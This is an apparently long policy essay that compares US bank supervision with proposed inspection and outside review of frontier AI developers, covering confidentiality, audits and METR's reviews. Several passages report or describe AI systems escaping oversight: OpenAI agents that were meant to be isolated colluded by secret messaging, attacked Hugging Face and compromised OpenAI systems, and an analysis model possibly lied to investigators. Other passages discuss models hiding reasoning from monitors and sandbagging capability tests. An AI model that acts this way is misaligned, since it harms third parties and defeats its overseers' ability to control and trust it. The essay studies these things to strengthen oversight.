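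The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share federal bank supervision. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American banking group with at least $100 billion in assets. The team meets senior managers regularly and reads their internal risk reports, a practice the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. It also examines particular subjects in depth, sometimes asking several banks the same questions to compare their answers.

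Examiners who find a problem issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Under the CAMELS system, they also score each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. If a bank doesn't improve, the agency can negotiate a confidential agreement with it or issue a formal order.

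Nearly all of this is confidential supervisory information, meaning what examiners learn and conclude about a bank. The law forbids the bank and others to reveal it without permission, so a bank can't advertise even an excellent rating. The agency owns the information. The cover of the Federal Reserve's 2019 examination report on Silicon Valley Bank (*Report of Commercial Bank Examination*, 2023) describes the report as the property of the Board of Governors, lent to the bank's directors and managers for their confidential use.

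Outsiders have few ways to obtain bank examination records. The Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports", as the Sun Journal notes. The exemption applies to a whole category of documents, so an agency doesn't have to show that a page contains a trade secret. In lawsuits, the agencies can invoke the bank examination privilege, which judges created. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1992 that the privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and that a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

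Bank examiners who reveal the results of an examination can face criminal charges, and the agencies have long warned that anyone else who does so may be prosecuted for taking government property. But Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* points out that many of these secrecy traditions have little basis in federal statute. The agencies created them largely through their own rules. An AI law should itself define what stays secret, because an agency that writes its own confidentiality rules also decides how much outsiders can learn about its mistakes.

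### New rules on sharing

The FDIC proposed in June 2026 to loosen some of its rules on sharing confidential supervisory information, and the OCC followed with its own proposal on August 3. Banks now generally need the FDIC's approval before sharing the agency's confidential information, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that under the proposals, banks could generally share the information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time. Service providers would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) notes that the OCC's version would also require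 them to be based in the United States.

The OCC, unlike the FDIC, would also drop its rule's references to criminal prosecution (Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*). The restrictions would not cover records that a bank creates for its own business rather than in response to the OCC (Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*). An AI law needs the same exception. Without it, a developer could show an inspector an embarrassing test result and then tell journalists that the law forbids discussing it.

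Most of these changes help banks do business but do little for the public. The main exception is a 25-year limit, after which the OCC's information might lose its heightened protection (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Historians would welcome this limit. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, by a historian of bank supervision, criticizes the current doctrine for often protecting documents regardless of their age or relevance.

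### Candour, runs and the exceptions

Bank supervisors give two reasons for keeping inspections confidential. Managers will speak more frankly about their problems if shareholders' lawyers can't obtain what they say, and bad news about a bank can cause a run. Customers who expect a run have a reason to join it, because a bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, and even a sound one can fail if enough people try to withdraw their money on the same day.

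An article in The Hill defends keeping ratings secret. It estimates that roughly half of the banks with the worst rating, 5, eventually recover, and argues that publication would leave them less time to do so. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* replies that supervisors also feared a loss of candour when they started telling banks their own ratings in the 1990s, but that research found supervision no less effective afterwards. That is only weak evidence about publication, because telling a bank its own rating doesn't give depositors a reason to withdraw their money, whereas publishing a bad rating could.

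Supervisors made an informative exception to their usual secrecy in 2009, during the financial crisis. Officials estimated how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a deeper recession, and published the results bank by bank. Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time, describes this first stress test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* as an improvised measure to restore confidence. Ten of the groups needed about $75 billion in new capital between them, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America, but no run followed the publication.

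New York Fed economists Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around the announcement of the 2009 stress test results. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital but not how much, and shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner looked at later tests as well. They found unusually large price movements and heavy trading when results came out, especially for riskier banks, and no sign that analysts did less research. So investors learned something new from the results without panicking. But in 2009 the Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately, so the experience is less reassuring about disclosing bad news when no rescue is available.

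Resolution plans, or "living wills", are another exception. Since 2012 the largest banks have had to explain to regulators how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Each plan has a public part describing the bank's main businesses and general strategy, and a confidential part with the operational details. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, were not credible. The regulators also published redacted versions of their letters to the banks, and none of the five suffered a run.

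Congress has also required the agencies since 1989 to publish most formal enforcement orders. Together these exceptions suggest that supervisors exaggerate the danger of publishing bad news about large banks, at least when the news comes with a plan to fix the problem. They are weaker evidence about candour, because stress tests and resolution plans use information that banks have to submit, while examiners value managers' willingness to admit problems nobody asked about.

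### Publishing the test itself

Until recently the Federal Reserve published its stress-test results but kept many details of its models secret, even from the banks. Banks objected to the secrecy because the models set their capital requirements. Industry groups sued in December 2024, the same month the Federal Reserve announced that it would change the tests. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on the models, on how it designs its hypothetical recessions and on the scenarios for 2026. It released comprehensive documentation of the models at the same time, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

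Michael Barr, by then a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and temporarily change their balance sheets to look safer on the day of the test. He expected banks to object to every feature that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about features that were too lenient. He also expected annual consultation to slow the models' development. Because the Federal Reserve couldn't "un-disclose" a model if the experiment went badly, he thought it should have asked whether to publish before doing so.

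Barr also calculated that new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase would have come from weakening the models, not from publishing them, and the Federal Reserve expected changes to another model to offset most of it.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the stress tests, so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve (2026)). Barr dissented again, because the requirements would no longer reflect banks' current risks (Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). The Federal Reserve approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on September 30 (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek comments every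 year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. According to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's results over two years from 2028, and it expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

It is too early to tell whether banks will game the published models, but gaming is a serious concern for AI. A developer that knows the questions in a dangerous-capability test can train its model to fail them while leaving the capability intact. The regulator should publish what each test measures, how it is scored and the results, but keep some questions secret from both developers and the public. Inspectors could run the secret questions themselves at the developer's office. Banks fairly complain about secret models that determine how much capital they must hold, and a developer would have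 a similar complaint if a secret test could block a release. Having an independent expert check the questions for errors would partly address that complaint.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, put much of the new money into long-term bonds, and took large paper losses when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California closed the bank that day.

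The bank then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led. Examiners had marked 12 as requiring immediate attention. Six findings from November 2021 concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. Three from May 2022 criticised the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme.

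Thirteen of the findings were about computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one was about interest rates. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. In witness testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a bank trade group described this style of supervision as closer to management consulting than to checking whether a bank is sound. The group had an interest in less intrusive examiners, but the list of findings supports its complaint. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

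Supervisors were slow to lower the bank's ratings to match their findings. They gave its liquidity the top rating until August 2022, then lowered it only to satisfactory. In the autumn of 2021, they decided they couldn't yet downgrade its governance, partly because their colleagues had rated it satisfactory a few months before. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

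Investors could have known quite a lot about the bank's losses. XBRL US (2023) points out that its public accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on its debt securities at the end of 2022, nearly as much as its entire equity. But Bloomberg Law reported that the bank had removed from its annual report a voluntary measure of interest-rate risk that it had published for a decade. The Congressional Research Service (2023) concluded that some causes of that spring's bank failures were visible in public filings, while others appeared only in detailed information restricted to regulators.

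Nobody outside could see that supervisors had judged the bank's risk management ineffective and had not made the bank fix it. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) identifies a conflict between securities law, which normally makes companies tell investors about important problems, and bank regulators' practice of treating problems like these as confidential. If the six liquidity findings had been public in November 2021, large depositors might have left gradually or forced the bank to change course. They might also have started the run 16 months earlier, when the bank had the same concentrated deposits but much smaller losses, so the crisis would probably have cost less.

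The Federal Reserve's review blames the bank's managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the risks and waited for more evidence, and a shift in policy that encouraged them to wait. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while it grew rapidly. Supervisory staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks. The review doesn't list secrecy among the causes, but secrecy made these problems easier to miss, since no legislator or journalist could ask why the findings were still open.

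After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published its supervisory letters to the bank, explaining in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. Outsiders could then judge how that bank was supervised, but they still can't compare it with the supervision of banks that survived. Tahyar (2025), a banking lawyer, told Congress that nobody can say whether supervision makes banks safer, because most researchers can't see even very old examination reports and nobody can replicate the few studies that use them.

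The Federal Reserve does publish totals for its bank ratings. In its June 2026 report, about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). But the Federal Reserve changed its rating system between those dates, so the total alone can't show whether the banks improved or the standard fell.

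### The Goldman Sachs leak

Confidentiality also depends on inspectors who may later work for the companies they inspect, or for those companies' advisers. Rohit Bansal spent about seven years at the New York Fed, where he examined a regional bank. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which assigned him to advise that bank. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents about the bank, and Bansal passed some of them to other Goldman staff.

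Goldman discovered this within months, reported it and dismissed Bansal. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the company $50 million in October 2015 and barred it for three years from certain consulting work involving the department's confidential information. The Federal Reserve fined it a further $36.3 million in August 2016, finding that Goldman staff had used confidential supervisory information in pitches to clients since at least 2012. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation, with fines of $5,000 and $2,000 respectively.

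Under a 2004 law, senior examiners who recently led a bank's supervision can't work for that bank for a year after they leave their job. The law didn't stop Bansal from joining Goldman, because he had examined a different bank. The same gap would be much more serious in AI, because an inspector who has learned a developer's training methods is worth most to its competitors. A ban on joining only the inspected company would still let the inspector work for them.

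### Inspectors at an AI developer

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, suggests that it might make sense to base some regulators permanently in developers' offices. They could see much that a written report leaves out. For example, the report on Larkspur 3, the imaginary model, gives a virology score of 61% against a danger threshold of 70%. An inspector with access to the test logs might find an earlier run that scored 72%, after which the team gave the model fewer attempts at each question. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in April 2022, when it dealt with a breach of its own limit on interest-rate risk by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits.

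The Larkspur report also says that experts review between 25% and 50% of changes to the training process. An inspector could sit beside the reviewers and see whether they spend an hour or ten seconds on each change. Inspectors could also hear from engineers who disagreed with a decision to release, compare what managers told the board with what the company told the public, and learn about a new internal model on the day staff started using it.

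Being on site doesn't guarantee that inspectors see the information they need. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. The bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the examiners. AI inspectors would need a right to search the developer's systems themselves, with penalties for staff who hide records.

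The inspectors would also have to be skilled enough to understand what they found. The Federal Reserve planned a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank and had 15 by December 2022. Suppose an AI regulator placed six inspectors at each of eight developers and kept 20 specialists at its headquarters. At $500,000 each for pay and overheads, these 68 people would cost $34 million a year, or $4.25 million per developer. That is less than 1% of revenue even for a company with revenue of $500 million, which barely counts as large. The staffing and pay figures are guesses, but the cost is clearly affordable.

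Pay is the harder problem. Congress lets the federal banking agencies pay more than the ordinary civil service, and they don't rely on yearly appropriations. An AI regulator would need the same two arrangements, with fees on developers replacing appropriations. It would still pay far less than a frontier developer offers a good researcher, but it could compete better for people who want access to several companies' models or would rather not work for any of them.

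*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on supervising frontier AI, warns that the supervisor will depend on the developer for access and for the expertise to understand what it sees. It also warns that the people able to do the work have often worked for a developer or will later. Inspectors who share an office with engineers for years may come to accept the engineers' view of what is normal. Before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, bank examiner Carmen Segarra secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to press Goldman Sachs over a deal that troubled them. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and her lawsuit failed.

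Secrecy makes such problems worse because outsiders can't tell a tactful supervisor from a captured one. Three writers in Open Banker, who usually disagree about bank policy, agree that extreme secrecy raises the risks of capture and complacency. An AI regulator should move inspectors between developers every two or three years and have a second team re-examine a sample of their conclusions. It should also bar inspectors from holding developers' shares, and from working for any frontier developer for at least a year after they leave. A longer ban would protect secrets better but would drive away researchers whose skills go out of date quickly, so the regulator might have to pay former inspectors while the ban lasts.

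Rotating inspectors among developers increases the number of secrets each inspector knows. The regulator can limit this by letting only a few specialists read about training techniques, always at the developer's office. In July 2026, after hackers had got into the OCC's email, bank regulators said they would restrict how they send and store the most sensitive material, and review some of it on site instead (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

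No American state's AI law gives officials a right to inspect. New York is best placed to add one, because its new AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and led the first case against Goldman. But a state inspector may have no authority over work that a developer does outside the state. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails at borders, and a developer could move an experiment it didn't want inspected abroad more easily than a bank could move its branches.

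### What inspectors should publish

Bank runs have no close counterpart in AI. If a regulator reveals that a model's safeguards are weak and half its customers leave, the model doesn't become more dangerous, and fewer people are exposed to it. The developer loses revenue, as the maker of any defective product would. Investors might panic and the company might cut its safety staff, but a regulator can forbid those cuts more easily than it can stop depositors from withdrawing money. The nearest equivalent to a run is a rush of attackers to exploit a flaw before the developer fixes it, and the 90-day delay for repairs deals with most of that risk.

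The need for candour and the protection of trade secrets still justify some secrecy. An engineer who tells an inspector that a monitoring system barely works should not see the remark published. So an AI law could keep inspectors' notes, conversations and raw evidence confidential, while requiring the regulator to publish each formal finding with the developer's name, the subject, the date and whether the problem is unresolved. If Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had worked under that rule, the public could have counted their findings as they accumulated.

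The Comptroller can already publish a bank's examination if the bank's response is unsatisfactory, and the AI regulator should have a similar power. For AI it would work better with a deadline. If a developer had not fixed an urgent problem within six months, the regulator would have to either publish a fuller account of the problem, without attack prompts or method information, or explain in writing why it was giving the developer more time. That would put pressure on the inspectors as well as the developer. Old inspection reports should become public after about five years, with anything that is still a trade secret removed, so that researchers can find out whether the inspections helped.

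## Using outside reviewers bound to confidentiality

No American state lets its officials inspect a frontier developer, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to give a private auditor access to their files. The auditor is an outside reviewer, a person or body other than the developer or regulator that reads confidential material under agreed restrictions and reports on it. The reviewer can tell people who see only the redacted report whether the missing passages matter. How much they should trust that judgment depends on what the reviewer saw and who could have blocked an unwelcome conclusion.

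### Illinois's annual audit

Section 10(d) of the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026 requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10, which contains the publication duties. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of what the developer published and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit.

In return, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing documents, and insist that the auditor read everything on the developer's premises. These security rules make leaks less likely, but a ban on keeping notes would also make the audit very hard to check. Financial auditors keep working papers so that others can later see the basis for their conclusions. The act exempts any working papers that reach state officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently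 expected AI auditors to have them too. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor keep full notes at the developer's office, on an encrypted computer that the developer may not open or destroy.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report, which the lead auditor signs, also names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes their method and the kinds of information they reviewed.

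That list doesn't mention redactions. But section 10 includes both the redaction clause and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful auditor should ask whether each redaction was necessary and whether any summary gives a false impression. A less careful auditor could note that the developer had marked its redactions and check nothing further. The audit doesn't seem to cover incident reports, because the duty to file them is in section 15.

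Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, so if the auditor wrote that the developer had no good reason to hide a failed safeguard test, the developer could redact that sentence too. The officials who enforce the act would then see a short justification for the redaction instead of the auditor's finding.

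Officials will already have this redacted copy, so their right to request one seems to add nothing. The Attorney General could argue that the right must therefore cover a less redacted version, but that argument is weak because the clause refers back to the ordinary redaction rule.

The act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so a competitor couldn't use one to get the full report from officials. This removes one of the best reasons for keeping the report from them. The risk of leaks remains, but officials could read the report at the developer's office, as the auditor does. The legislature could allow this by amending a single clause. Developers must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, so officials might also be able to read earlier audits.

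Other states and Congress may copy the scheme. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state act only if that regime requires comparable independent audits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation."

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

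Nobody has yet done an Illinois audit, but METR, whose researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, has reviewed several confidential safety reports. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed what the redactions in Anthropic's report covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions justified on balance. They concerned details of data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research, and Anthropic had marked each one where it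 occurred. But METR's conclusion depended partly on a redacted passage about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the passage, and the published report then described the kind of evidence METR had seen.

METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a mistake. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for suspicious statements in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model trained that way might learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, where monitors look for them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure in training was negligible, then investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts wouldn't have revealed this, so a reviewer needs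 to be able to ask questions as well as read.

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions, four labelled by Anthropic as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five, but noted that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. METR was applying a general balancing test. An auditor in Illinois would have to be stricter, because the act lets developers redact trade secrets but not all commercially sensitive information.

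METR also had non-public information beyond the redacted passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not judge whether each answer belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic said that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had staff look at those tasks separately, which largely reassured METR.

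Unpublished evidence mattered even more in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. The section had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

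METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the employee survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which is too broad to show that they thought the probability was very low. Anthropic had also gone back to five employees whose first answers suggested more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A statement that all the redactions were justified would have been true, but it would not have revealed these problems.

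A more recent disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

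### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate on its premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms and results.

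OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a broader set. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they believe covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board. This made the report much better, but the investigators had no right to the extra data. Had OpenAI refused, they would have had to publish from the smaller sample or not at all.

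They also missed some important evidence. They could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the attack. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed period ended on July 13, before agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure in a later episode. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the adequacy of the safeguards, and OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reported that in late July METR had urged companies to let independent researchers conduct, or at least review, deeper investigations into the causes of serious incidents.

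The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Auditors will face the same difficulty whenever there is this much evidence. They could run a model with downloadable weights on a computer inside the developer's building. This would avoid both the conflict of interest and the need to send secrets to a competitor, though the model might analyze the evidence less well.

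OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. They state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

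The table compares these reviews with a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

| Review | What METR did not see or could not check | Company's control over publication | METR's view of the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Could not verify estimates of the growth in effective computing power; interviewed only one employee | Could check for confidential information; made no changes | Justified on balance |
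| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Relied on Anthropic's answers about changes in training; did not assess unredacted omissions | Redactions and a general veto; METR reworded one minor point | All five reasonable, but part of one passage could be public |
| Anthropic, automated research (May 2026) | Saw only summaries of the follow-up talks with employees | Redactions and a general veto; neither used | None to assess; did not assess omissions |
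| Four companies (May 2026) | Depended on the information each company supplied | No veto, but each could redact facts about itself or withdraw silently | Nothing important removed without a note |
| OpenAI agents (August 2026) | The main model, OpenAI's systems and events after July 13 | Could redact nearly anything non-public | Nothing important removed without a note |

### Levels of assurance

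*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding arrangement, in which third parties would verify developers' claims about safety and security and keep checking their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would examine the whole organisation as well as individual models. The paper observes that developers can currently influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

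The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate what readers must assume to believe an audit's conclusions. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic are much nearer the bottom, because they depend on the company answering questions honestly.

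The levels would be useful in law because "audited" can describe very different amounts of work. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues say standards for assessing AI companies are at an early stage. Until better ones exist, an auditor could at least list the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as that the developer handed over every test run.

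A higher level of assurance usually requires more kinds of access. Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds in a 2024 paper on AI audits. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor study or modify the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its code, documents and internal results.

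For Larkspur 3, the imaginary model, black-box access would let the auditor run a new virology test. White-box access would let the auditor retrain a copy to see whether the model had been hiding some of its ability. But only the company's records would reveal an earlier run that had crossed the danger threshold. An auditor checking a safety report therefore needs the test logs at least as much as the model.

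### Checking a model without taking data away

The simplest technical aid is a secure room. The reviewer works at the developer's office on a computer with no internet connection, leaves their phone outside, and takes away only a report that the developer has checked for secrets. This protects documents well, but the developer can watch what the reviewer reads and guess what the reviewer suspects. The developer can also see any test questions the reviewer brings and could train its next model on them.

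A secure enclave can let a reviewer test a model without holding a copy of it or showing the developer the test questions. The enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program on data that even the computer's operator cannot read. To test Larkspur 3, the developer and the reviewer would first agree on a program that puts the reviewer's questions to the model and counts the harmful answers. The chip would then produce a signed certificate identifying the exact program it had loaded. After checking the certificate, the developer would send the model and the reviewer would send the questions, each encrypted so that only that enclave could decrypt it. The program would release only the agreed result, such as a failure rate of 3%.

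OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They used a small public model and public test data in place of secret ones, so the pilot demonstrated the method but didn't show that a developer would trust it with a frontier model or that it would run fast enough at that size.

Enclaves also have security flaws. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the enclave is in its own data centre. A neutral site would be safer for the reviewer, but the developer would then worry about the security of its model.

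Even a perfect enclave proves only that a certain program tested a certain file. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would have to compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. Enclaves are also poor at open-ended investigation, because the reviewer must decide in advance what the program will measure. In the OpenAI case, nobody could have written a program to count messages on a secret message board before knowing that the agents had created one.

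Fingerprints would also be useful for documents and would cost almost nothing. If a developer published the fingerprint of its unredacted report on the same day as the redacted version, an auditor or court could later check whether the developer had changed the full text. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the contents, provided the developer added random characters to the report before fingerprinting it, so that nobody could confirm a guess at the text.

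Some reviewers will still need to keep confidential material on their own systems. In a February post, METR (2026) explained that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the people evaluating that model see its outputs. Staff practise answering awkward questions, since even denying that they have access to a model can reveal information, and they must base comments about AI companies only on public information. These precautions are sensible, but they leave some of the people who know most about a developer's safety able to say little about it outside a formal review.

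### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different firm the next year, and the act does not clearly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. American financial auditors had similar incentives to please their clients until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by banning them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and requiring the partners in charge to rotate.

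METR takes donations and accepted no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation. It did use free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at the company's usual prices. Large investigations need a lot of computing power, so banning free access would exclude most nonprofits. A better rule would require the developer to provide the access and the reviewer to disclose it.

Donor-funded reviewers still depend on developers for access, and their funding can create other suspicions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. A developer can also refuse a voluntary review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model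 to a British government institute for testing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review one of the company's risk reports. A model can read far more of a company's records than a human team can. Although it needs no fee, it isn't an outside reviewer, because the company under review trained it and wrote its instructions.

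A mandatory scheme would probably work best if the regulator approved a list of reviewers, assigned one to each developer for about three years and paid them from a fund that all large developers pay into. A developer could object to a reviewer with a real conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but couldn't pick the most lenient one. The list might be very short at first. If it had only two or three organisations, the regulator would have to let each of them review several competing developers and require a separate team for each developer.

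### Who can stop publication

Control over publication is already disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings might reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic tried to control publication of independent safety audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information.

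A developer needs a chance to check a review, because a reviewer may not realise that competitors would learn about a training technique from a harmless-looking number, but it doesn't need a veto over the conclusions. Anthropic never used the veto it held over METR's 2026 reviews, and METR hopes to limit developers to redactions in future agreements. We can't infer from published reviews how often developers would use a veto, because a vetoed review never appears. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that its reviews were under way, so people would at least have noticed if one had never been published.

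Silent withdrawal is worse in this respect. In the four-company pilot, any participant could have left before approving the use of its confidential information, and nobody outside would have known. METR also held back a few unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part at all, but a reviewer doesn't need to make them when the law compels the review.

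A statute could give the developer 14 days to propose redactions to the reviewer's report, on the same grounds that apply to its own documents. If the reviewer disagreed, the regulator would decide. The developer could publish a reply, but it could not change the reviewer's findings or tone, or delay the report by not responding.

### What the reviewer must tell the state

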